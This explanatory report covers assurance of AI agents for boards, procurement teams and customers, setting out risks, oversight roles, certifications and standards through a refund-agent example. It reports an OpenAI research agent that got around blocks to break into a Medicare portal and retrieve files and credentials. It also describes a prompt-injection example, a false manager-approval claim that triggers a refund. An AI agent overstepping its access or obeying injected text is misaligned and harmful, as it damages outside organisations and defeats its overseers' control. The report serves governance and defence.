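# Assurance of AI agents for boards, customers and procurement teams

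## AI agents, their risks and what assurance means

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or editing a file, with limited human direction. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer consumers, write software, process invoices and do research. An agent that does this work badly can cost its owner money or harm people who never chose to deal with it, so organisations that buy agents increasingly ask for assurance. Assurance is evidence, usually checked by someone other than the party responsible, that gives a third party grounds to rely on a claim. Much of the demand comes from boards of directors, procurement teams that choose suppliers, and customers, which here means organisations that buy an agent and rely on it in their own work.

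### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person has to read that text and act on it before an error has any effect. An agent starts from a goal. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an article for the audit firm Schellman, describes how the agent divides the goal into subtasks, chooses how to do each one, uses tools to act, evaluates the result and adjusts. It typically repeats this cycle hundreds of times before a person sees the output, if anyone does.

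An online shop's chatbot can tell a consumer what the returns policy is, while its agent can read the consumer's complaint, look up the order, apply the policy and send the money back. Both may use the same language model, but the agent also has tools and permission to use them without asking. This makes mistakes harder to undo, since the money may have left the account by the time anyone notices.

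Several parties are involved in that refund. The model developer trains the AI model. The seller, often a different company, builds the agent around the model by writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and limiting what the agent may do alone. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, calls this layer a harness. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, describes a harness as the agentic scaffolding around a model. The customer, here the shop, also makes choices, most importantly which of its systems the agent can access. Finally, the agent's actions affect the shop's consumers, its staff and sometimes people with no connection to the shop.

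One company can fill two of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own agents. When different companies fill them, it is hard to determine who is at fault. If the agent refunds the wrong person, the model may have misread the complaint, the seller may have written a vague instruction, or the shop may have supplied an out-of-date customer list. Sigman lists this diffusion of accountability among the gaps that agents create in older AI governance schemes, which focused on accuracy, bias and transparency.

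### Five kinds of risk

The most obvious risk is that an agent takes a wrong or unauthorised action, such as refunding $2,000 instead of $200 or cancelling an order nobody asked it to cancel. An agent can act wrongly within its permissions, and it can also exceed them while pursuing the task its owner set. A buyer who checks only whether the task was completed will miss when an agent exceeds its permissions.

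Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent act against its instructions. For example, a consumer falsely writes in a complaint form that a manager has already approved a full refund to a new card, and the agent pays it. The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The false refund depends on three weaknesses that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns can open new paths for attackers when AI is badly designed or governed: excessive system access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards.

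Data leakage means that information reaches someone who should not have it, such as when an agent answers a question about one order with another consumer's home address. Agents increase this risk because they need broad access to be useful and can send data out through emails and web requests as well as replies.

A change in the underlying model can alter an agent's behaviour even if the seller has not changed its own code. For example, when the model developer replaces one version with another, an agent that used to pass large refunds to a person might begin to approve them itself. Test results from before the switch would then no longer describe the agent in use. A new model is the most abrupt cause of such drift, but an agent's behaviour also varies with the context, the tools available and the responses it gets from other systems.

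Another risk is that decisions cannot be traced. For example, a consumer disputes a refusal, and the shop cannot find out which rule or message led to it. The direct harm may be slight, but without a usable record the shop will struggle to detect the other failures, correct them or show who should pay for them.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an agent at OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though nobody had instructed it to. According to a company statement quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model and had asked it to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to answer from published statistics, but the model had difficulty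 finding them.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, where it ran commands on the server without an account or password, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said the agent found a way around blocks that were clearly telling it "no".

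The damage was small. The portal offers aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Part of the anger concerned the delay. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of old training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It sent an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff picked it up the next afternoon. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary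 inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might not have been discovered without the email.

OpenAI's and the government's accounts both changed after the email. On 10 September OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. On 28 September it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which, in the version IT-Online carried, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. On 24 September Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had described the agents' dealings with three other Australian sites as apparently "entirely normal". Four days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting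 system, and had tried but failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

This was an unauthorised action in the sense above, and a test that scored only the final answer would have missed it. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that evaluations should look at the paths agents take as well as whether they complete the task. The case is weaker evidence about agents on the market, because the model was internal and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Services Australia had also not bought the model, so it had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell it, whereas a customer could demand answers through its contract.

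### The parts of assurance

Accountants have long dealt with the problem of relying on someone else's account, and their terms apply fairly well to AI agents. The international standard ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than historical financial information, requires every engagement to have at least three parties (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, 2022). The responsible party is accountable for what is being examined. The practitioner, or assessor, gathers evidence and gives a conclusion. The intended users use that conclusion to help them make decisions. The assessor can be neither the responsible party nor a user, and the responsible party cannot be the only user. A seller's tests of its own agent, though useful, are therefore not assurance in this sense.

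A claim, a set of criteria and a body of evidence connect the three parties. In the case of the shop, the whole arrangement might look like this:

| Part | Term in ISAE 3000 | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Responsible party | The seller that built the agent |
| Claim | Subject matter information | "The agent sends every refund above $200 to a person for approval" |
| Criteria | Criteria | A written procedure: which requests to try, how many, what counts as a failure |
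| Evidence | Evidence | Test records, permission settings, logs of live refunds |
| Assessor | Practitioner | An outside firm that runs or inspects the tests |
| User | Intended user | The shop's procurement team, deciding whether to buy |

Assurance depends heavily on the criteria used. ISAE 3000 requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to the users. "Our agent is safe" fails as a criterion because it doesn't specify what result would show the agent to be unsafe. Completeness is harder to achieve. A procedure that tests a thousand polite refund requests and no dishonest ones may be reliable and easy to follow but still omit prompt injection.

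Assessors also work to different depths. For *reasonable assurance*, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion directly on the claim. For *limited assurance*, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything has come to light to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A hurried reader can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. Sellers of agents already offer several documents that draw on some or all of these parts, including ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates. The same questions apply to each document: who made the claim, what criteria was it assessed against, and what evidence supports the conclusion?

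Assurance concerns people's grounds for believing that an agent is safe, which is different from whether it is safe. An agent can be safe even if nobody has examined it, and it can do harm after a careful assessor has passed it.

Even if general laws are the right way to govern AI agents, a buyer who wants to know how an agent behaves needs more than a statement that it is lawful. In November, when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims of such breaches. The government now plans to make reporting compulsory. Until it does, a company may be able to comply with the law without telling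 those affected. Johnson, in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, compared governing agents through general laws to regulating drones with road rules. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School defended the approach, arguing that AI's uses are too varied for anything but a search for specific gaps.

In marketing, the seller picks both the claim and the evidence, and nobody has the job of looking for evidence against the claim. Marketing can be hard to distinguish from assurance. Sigman's article gives a useful account of how agents work, but it also recommends certification, and an audit firm benefits when readers conclude that they need an assessment.

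Assurance also differs from a guarantee, which promises a result or compensation if the result is not achieved. Suppose an assessor sends the refund agent 300 independent test requests and sees no failures. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (roughly three divided by the number of trials). For a shop with 10,000 requests a month, that would be about 100 failures. This estimate holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones.

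### Why buyers see less than sellers

A board is the group of directors who oversee an organisation and answer for how it is run. Directors seldom work with the agent directly. They learn about it from papers that executives write, and the executives depend on what the seller has told them. Under ISAE 3000, the user of an assurance report and the responsible party can belong to the same organisation. For example, a supervisory board may seek assurance about information from the executive board.

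The procurement team compares sellers, sets the conditions of purchase and runs the contract process. It sees the agent mostly before the agent handles the organisation's real data, through the seller's documents, questionnaire answers and demonstrations. The customer's operating staff see more once the agent is in use, including its output and any logs the seller provides. They do not see the seller's internal tests or the agent's failures at other customers, and they may not hear of an incident unless the contract requires the seller to report it.

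A seller that builds on another company's model also has blind spots, because it knows that model largely through the developer's documentation and its own testing. Its customers may then be two steps removed from the people who trained the model. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds it supervises in late 2025 and found shortcomings that included over-reliance on outside AI vendors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). These are large firms with specialist risk staff, so a smaller buyer is unlikely to do better.

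Secrecy explains only part of the 83-day gap between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days without telling Services Australia, but for up to 54 days before that, it did not know either. A duty to disclose could have shortened only the later period. Shortening the earlier one would have required someone to watch the agent while it worked. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories cannot see its own agent probing someone else's system in real time, organizations using agents should assume that they cannot either without dedicated monitoring. A security company has reason to say this, but the dates support Sharma's point. OpenAI has since said that its current monitoring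 would have caught the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. Because OpenAI was the responsible party, a buyer would want to know who else had tested that claim.

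## Which role decides about which risk

OpenAI has said that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach. That statement involves four separate jobs: answering for the harm when an agent breaks into another organisation's system, running the monitoring, testing whether it works, and making a decision based on the test. Boards, procurement teams and operating staff do different jobs for different risks, and a job can go undone when each assumes another is doing it.

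### Owning, controlling, checking and relying

The *owner* of a risk answers for the outcome and has the authority to accept the risk, reduce it or stop the activity. The *controller* operates a measure that limits the risk. The *checker* gathers evidence about whether the measure works, and the *user* relies on that evidence to make a decision. These roles overlap with those in ISAE 3000, where the practitioner acts as the checker, the intended user relies on the evidence, and the responsible party may be the owner, the controller or both.

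For example, a shop might forbid its agent to pay out more than $200. The head of customer service owns the risk of wrong refunds because they can switch the agent off and have to explain the losses. The payments team controls the risk by setting a cap in the payment system that the agent cannot change. An internal auditor checks the cap by attempting a $250 refund. The board uses the auditor's result when deciding whether the agent may serve more stores.

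One person can do several of these jobs, and in a small firm often has to. The riskiest combination is probably controller and checker, because people who build a safeguard tend to test it on the cases they had in mind when they built it.

Someone who relies on another person's check still owns the risk. If the auditor passes the cap and it fails a month later, the head of customer service still owns the loss. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice one page summary* says company directors should "gain assurance" that the organisation rehearses its incident plan at least once a year, so other people run the rehearsal. In a real incident, however, directors themselves take responsibility for regulatory duties such as reporting. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), a paper for boards, likewise says that management and the board remain responsible for an agent's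 decisions, and that management should be able to demonstrate that its controls work in practice.

### Duties inside one company

The best-known division of these jobs is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body. The first line is the managers and staff who deliver a product or service and manage its risks. The second line is specialists in fields such as compliance and security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which gives the governing body, usually a board, a view independent of management. Banks know an older version as "the three lines of defence", a phrase that appears in international principles for bank governance summarised by Better Regulation, a regulatory information service.

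The second line is the hardest to classify. The Institute treats second-line specialists as part of management, so it considers only internal audit fully independent. A glossary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) instead groups risk management and compliance with internal audit, as functions that assess and report independently of management. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, expects a bank's risk management function to monitor risks and recommend ways of controlling them. Risk specialists may therefore end up checking measures they proposed.

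The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies a similar structure to developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with *systemic risk*, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice*, a developer assigns four responsibilities:

- *Oversight* goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
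- *Ownership* goes to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- *Support and monitoring* goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities.
- *Assurance* goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the overseeing body and brings in outside assessors where appropriate.

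Under the rule, the chief risk officer cannot also be responsible for the activity that creates the risks they monitor, which partly addresses the worry about the second line. This separation is weaker in small companies, where the supervisory board may periodically assess the company's risk processes itself, so the same people carry out the assessment and use it.

The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* briefing warns that the Code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with the way companies already assign responsibility. However, the Code is voluntary, and Measure 8.1 lets companies divide the duties to suit their own governance. The detailed arrangement above is a safe harbour, so a developer that adopts it, as appropriate to its risks, can presume that it has satisfied the measure. The Code's narrow scope is a larger limitation for buyers, because a developer could follow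 Measure 8.1 fully and still produce no evidence about whether a shop's agent pays the right refunds.

### Duties along the supply chain

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts with the organisation that deploys an agent. That organisation remains accountable for what the agent does, even though the framework places several companies upstream of it, including model developers, platform providers, toolmakers and the firms that build agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that deploying organisations are legally accountable even though the framework is voluntary.

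IMDA gives an example that divides responsibility within the deploying organisation among four groups. "Key decision makers" set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data and the route for escalating problems. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams write the baseline safeguards and test them in simulated attacks. Users follow the rules and report faults. Board members and department heads are both key decision makers, so the example does not separate the director who oversees a risk from the manager who owns it. It also has no procurement team and no internal auditor, and a company that copied it would have teams checking their own work. IMDA offers it only as an illustration, and elsewhere advises organisations to audit whether human approval still works, for example by tracking how often people reject an agent's proposals.

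The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides duties between companies in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains. Under its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, the seller of an AI application engages assessors at least once a year, and they must be independent of the teams that develop and run the system. Under its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the customer obtains the seller's audit report or certificate, looks for gaps that matter to its own use, raises them, and follows up on whether the seller has fixed critical findings.

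Besides reading the report, the customer is responsible for controls inside its own organisation and for monitoring what the AI produces, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A shop therefore uses evidence about the seller's safeguards and manages its own, such as the cap in its payment system. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) separates the roles of model providers, companies that run the models, application developers, data providers and users, and treats governance as a role of its own.

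All four schemes leave an organisation responsible for its own risks even when it relies on someone else's work. They differ most over who does the checking and who learns the result. In the Three Lines Model and the EU Code, the checker reports to the company's own board. In the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, the customer also receives the findings, which makes the matrix the most useful of the four to a procurement team. IMDA's scheme is the most useful to operating staff because it covers live monitoring and human approval in detail. A retailer buying an agent would need to combine parts of several schemes.

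### A refund agent with a $200 limit

Suppose a retailer buys an agent that handles 40,000 refund conversations a month and may pay up to $200 in each without asking anyone. It could pay out as much as $8 million a month. The board decides that the retailer can tolerate $20,000 a month in wrong refunds. If every wrong refund were for the full $200, that would allow 100 of them, or 0.25 per cent of conversations.

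To test the agent against the board's figure, the procurement team needs about 1,200 test requests with no wrong refund, by the three-divided-by-trials rule. With only 300 such requests, the retailer could still face 400 wrong refunds a month and losses of up to $80,000. Without the board's figure, the team would have no particular reason to consider 300 tests too few.

Operating staff then check 1,200 randomly chosen live conversations each month, which takes one person about a week at two minutes each. If they find six wrong refunds, the estimated rate is 0.5 per cent, or 200 wrong refunds a month costing up to $40,000. The true rate could be close to 1 per cent, which would put the possible loss at about $79,000. To bring the possible loss back under $20,000 at that higher rate, staff would have to cut the agent's limit to about $50 and send larger refunds to a person. They need authority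 to do this the same day, without waiting for the next board meeting.

The retailer could instead have a person approve everything. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require human approval. But at one minute each, approving all 40,000 monthly conversations would take about 670 hours, or roughly four full-time staff, who would probably soon be approving without reading. Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, requires approval for only some internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60 per cent of requests alone, and a selection of these is audited every two weeks. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent and does not handle the remaining 10 per cent,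 which include security changes.

The estimates above don't hold for prompt injection, because they treat errors as independent accidents, and an attacker who finds a message that works can send it again. A hundred successful uses would exhaust the month's tolerance, perhaps within an hour, so the retailer also needs a limit on total payments per hour or per day.

The table sets out the decisions for each risk. A question belongs in it only if some answer would change what that role does.

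| Risk | Role | Decision | Question | Evidence that could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unauthorised action | Board | How much loss to tolerate | "What could a bad month cost us?" | A loss estimate above $20,000 |
| | Procurement team | Whether to accept this agent at a $200 limit | "How often does it pay when our policy forbids it?" | Failures in 1,200 tests based on the retailer's own policy |
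| | Operating staff | Whether to lower the limit or pause the agent | "Were last month's refunds right?" | The monthly sample of live conversations |
| Prompt injection | Board | Whether an agent that reads strangers' messages may move money alone | "How much could one attacker take before we stopped it?" | Money lost and time taken in a simulated attack |
| | Procurement team | Which safeguards to require | "Does the limit hold even if someone fools the agent?" | Attack tests on the version for sale |
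| | Operating staff | When to block an account or shut the agent down | "Are many accounts sending similar text?" | A burst of refunds to new cards |
| Data leakage | Board | Which personal data the agent may see | "Does a refund require this?" | A list of accessible data that goes beyond what refunds need |
| | Procurement team | Whether the seller keeps consumers' data apart | "Can one consumer obtain another's order?" | Tests from accounts with different access rights |
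| | Operating staff | When to withdraw access | "What did the agent send, and to whom?" | Logs of lookups and outgoing messages |
| Change in the model | Board | Who may approve a new model | "Who can stop a change?" | A past change that nobody approved |
| | Procurement team | Whether to buy without control over versions | "Can we stay on the version we tested?" | The seller's record of past updates |
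| | Operating staff | Whether to keep the $200 limit after a change | "Does it still decide as it did before?" | A repeat of the same tests |
| Untraceable decisions | Board | Whether to let the agent refuse refunds alone | "Could we explain a refusal to a court?" | Failed attempts to reconstruct old disputes |
| | Procurement team | Which records the seller must supply | "Can we read them without the seller's help?" | A complete sample record for one refund |
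| | Operating staff | Whether to overturn a refusal | "Which rule and message led to this?" | A log entry that contradicts the stated reason |

Testers already collect some of this evidence. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited for data leakage. The test covered seven user accounts and four business areas, including property and hospitality. Using accounts with restricted access, testers gradually steered long conversations towards forbidden topics, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the agent's answers with those it gave to authorised accounts. A procurement team could ask a seller for a version of this test that uses consumers' orders instead of hotel revenues. The board would learn little about wrong refunds from it, so a good result should not reassure them about the $20,000.

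The decisions can also conflict. Detailed logs help staff explain a refusal, but they contain names, addresses and complaints that the agent or an attacker could leak. If the procurement team demands full records while the board restricts personal data, someone with authority over both risks has to choose. At this retailer, that is probably the head of customer service.

### When the model changes and nobody notices

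Suppose the retailer buys the agent in March after 1,200 tests without a failure. In June the model developer replaces the model but keeps its name, and the seller doesn't change its own code. The new version grants refunds slightly more often to consumers who missed the 30-day return deadline. Wrong refunds rise from 0.1 per cent of conversations to 0.5 per cent, or from 40 a month to 200.

Nobody complains, because the people who receive the money have no reason to. If 24,000 conversations normally end in a refund, another 160 add less than 1 per cent, which ordinary monthly variation would hide. The board remembers that the agent did well in March, and the procurement team has closed its file. Operating staff, if they have let the monthly sample lapse, look mainly at complaints, which have not risen. The table gives each role a decision about model changes, but each role relies on someone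 else to report a change before it decides.

The EU Code would not close this gap. Under the *Code of Practice*, a developer must reassess a model before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines its case that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must then give the updated report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, normally within five business days. A change that only makes the model more generous about late returns would not trigger this duty, because it has no bearing on systemic risk. The Code's Transparency chapter comes closer, because under it developers keep their documentation current, supply the relevant parts to companies that build on the model, and normally answer those companies' further requests within 14 days. The seller receives this information, but nothing in these measures requires anyone to pass it on to the retailer.

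Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, the provider should arrange a fresh assessment after a significant change, such as a new model, but the seller may not know about the change or may not consider it significant. IMDA advises deploying organisations to carry out a review when a model is updated. It gives the example of the professional services firm PwC Singapore, where the team that built a report-writing agent also watches for model changes so that the employees who use the agent do not have to. This works for PwC because the same team chooses the model, whereas the retailer's staff may not know which model their agent uses.

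The retailer can, however, watch the agent's behaviour directly. Operating staff could run the agent every week on a fixed set of 300 borderline requests for which the retailer has already agreed the answers. The monthly random sample would contain about one wrong refund before the change and six after it, enough to raise suspicion but only at the end of the month. A weekly test full of late returns would probably reveal the shift within days. A contract can also require the seller to give notice of model changes, but the weekly test works even when the seller hasn't been told about a change. The test needs a named person to run it, with authority to lower the limit when the answers change.

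### When the harm falls on an outsider

Suppose a consumer falsely claims that a courier stole a parcel worth $35. The retailer's policy allows a refund, so the agent pays it and records the reason as "theft by courier". The retailer's software passes the reason to the delivery company, which suspends the courier.

The refund is within the limit and follows the policy. The consumer lied but did not inject any instructions. The agent sent no data without permission, the model has not changed, and the log is complete. One could call the recorded reason a wrong action, since the agent treated an allegation as a fact. But the retailer's tests scored refunds because refunds cost it money, and nobody scored the reasons. The driver is not on a board, does not buy from the seller and may never learn that an agent was involved. Services Australia was the same kind of outsider in the Medicare breach.

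Of the four schemes, the EU Code covers outsiders most explicitly. The systemic risks in the *Code of Practice* include risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, whoever the victims are. When a serious incident involves its model, a developer reports the harm and the affected group to the authorities. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers should also make it easier for third parties to report incidents. But one driver's suspension would probably fall below these thresholds, and the Code states no duty to tell the victim about a report.

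IMDA's list of harms also covers people and organisations other than the buyer, since it includes unfair decisions and disruption to other organisations' systems. Its advice on complaints is narrower, because it recommends giving users a human contact if an agent malfunctions or makes a decision they dislike, and the driver is not a user. The customer's duties in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix concern security, privacy and compliance risks within the customer's own organisation. Dayos sensibly asks how bad a mistake would be, but does not specify for whom.

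The retailer could add a sixth row to the table for harm to people outside the transaction. The board would decide which harms to rule out even when they cost the retailer nothing, such as passing on an accusation that no person has reviewed. The procurement team would ask for tests that score everything the agent writes or sends, as well as what it pays. Operating staff would run a complaints channel open to anyone, including couriers, and would have the power to correct a record. These measures cost the retailer money, while most of the benefit goes to people like the driver. A procurement team comparing two sellers on price has little reason to insist on them unless the law, the board or the fear of bad publicity gives it one.

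## What certificates, tests and disclosures can show

When a procurement team asks how a seller manages its agent's risks, the seller usually sends documents it already has, such as a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate or the system card of the underlying model. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 provide evidence about an organisation, such as who approves changes and who may see consumers' data. AIUC-1 certificates and system cards mainly show how a particular agent or model behaved in tests. *What is the AIUC-1 standard*, a guide from Fini, a company that sells customer-support agents, reports that procurement teams ask whether one document can replace another, and answers that the documents apply to different things.

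Evidence about how a seller is run, such as its written policies, cannot show whether its agent applies the retailer's 30-day return deadline correctly. It still matters, because a test covers only the version tested. After the next update, the retailer depends on the seller having people who repeat the tests and act on the results.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is an attestation report that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed. The seller's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria, and an independent accounting firm tests the controls and gives an opinion. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the seller chooses which others to add. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles transactions completely,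 accurately and with authorisation. This category is the most relevant to wrong refunds, so the retailer should check whether the seller included it.

In a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also assesses whether they operated effectively over a period, which Fini puts at six to twelve months. Suppose the seller made 400 changes to its agent in that period and requires a second engineer to approve each one. An auditor might pick 25 changes at random and check for the approvals. If all 25 were approved, as many as 44 of the 400 could still lack approval, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Auditors also look at other evidence, such as a software setting that blocks any release without approval, which is stronger evidence than the sample.

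A perfect record of approved changes is little evidence that an agent handles refunds well. The auditor checks that an engineer approved each change, but may not check whether the agent made better decisions afterwards. If the engineer approves a new instruction that makes the agent too generous with late returns, the approval control has still worked as designed.

Buyers often learn more from the rest of the report than from the opinion. The auditor lists exceptions, which are cases where a control failed, and can still give a favourable opinion after finding several. The seller lists controls that its customers have to operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. It may also exclude its suppliers' controls from the report, which auditors call the carve-out method. If the seller has excluded the model developer's controls, the retailer will need other evidence about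 how the developer handles the text of consumers' complaints.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify against it

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, duties and reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation must define the scope of its system (clause 4), give its leaders responsibility for it (5), and assess AI risks, including effects on individuals and societies, and plan how to treat them (6). It must then provide staff and resources (7), carry out the plans (8), audit and review the results (9) and correct what went wrong (10).

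Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, which range from data and the AI system's life cycle to relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation doesn't have to adopt all of them. It records which ones it applies, and why it leaves out the rest, in a Statement of Applicability. Two sellers with the same certificate can therefore operate different controls, and a procurement team can't see the difference from the certificates alone. For a refund agent, the team would check the Statement for the controls on testing, monitoring in use, event logs, suppliers and telling users about incidents.

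The standard also lets the organisation set its own pass mark. Under the control on testing, a seller defines how it will verify its AI systems and by what criteria. It might decide that an agent is ready when it handles 95 per cent of refund requests correctly, document that decision and follow it. An auditor could find nothing wrong with that. But the remaining 5 per cent would be 2,000 of the retailer's 40,000 monthly conversations, and its board will tolerate only 100 wrong refunds.

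Certifying bodies normally audit in two stages, first the documents and then the system in operation. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifying bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. An accreditation authority can check a certifying body against this standard. Buyers should look for that accreditation, because without it they have little evidence beyond the body's own claim that its auditors understand AI.

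The certificate's scope needs the same attention. A seller might certify the team that makes its document-search product and display the certificate on a web page advertising its refund agent.

### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

EN 18286 is meant to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires them to run a quality management system. Providers are, broadly, the companies that develop such systems or put their own name on them. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that adopted the standard, describes high-risk systems as those that pose significant potential harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples include AI in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement.

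A company that follows a harmonised European standard can gain a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research service, the presumption depends on publication in the Official Journal of the EU. EN 18286 has met this condition. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its adoption date as 12 July 2026 and the date it became applicable as 14 October, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal.

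Sellers may be less careful about the dates in their brochures. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release from the UK's national standards body, advertised a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" on 23 July, twelve weeks before the standard became applicable. The phrase is also too broad, because the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, which are those for the provider's quality management system. It does not extend to the Act's separate requirements for a high-risk system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

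ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption, because the EU has not made it a harmonised standard under the Act. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* traces this to May 2024, when the AI Office said that the standard only partly matched the Act's final wording. In webinar slides, BSI (2026) compared the standard with each element of Article 17 and found nothing that corresponds to a strategy for legal compliance, reporting serious incidents under the Act, or communicating with the authorities. Annex A of the standard has a control on telling users about incidents, but telling users does not fulfil a duty to report to a regulator.

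BSI also found that Article 17 requires design, verification and validation for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes and lets the organisation select its controls. BSI sells the new standard, EN 18286, so it has a commercial interest in these gaps, but readers can confirm in Annex A that the controls are optional. BSI does not present EN 18286 as a replacement for ISO/IEC 42001.

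The presumption probably has little direct value for the retailer, because an agent that pays refunds of up to $200 is unlikely to count as high-risk. It would matter more to a company that buys an agent to screen job applicants, though the legal duty may not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. The company would also need separate evidence that the agent ranks applicants fairly.

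### AIUC-1, from scoping to retests

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. According to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, the standard has 51 requirements under six headings, and the detailed controls depend on what each agent can do. The headings are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

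The seller and its auditor begin by defining which product or agent they will assess, reviewing its architecture and agreeing what evidence the auditor needs, according to the audit firm Sensiba. The scope they set determines how useful the certificate is to a particular buyer. Suppose the seller certifies an agent that answers questions and looks up orders, and the retailer then connects it to a payment system. The retailer's agent can now lose money in ways that the tested agent could not. The retailer could not tell whether the payment tool was tested if the scope read only "customer support agent", with no list of tools, data flows and model versions.

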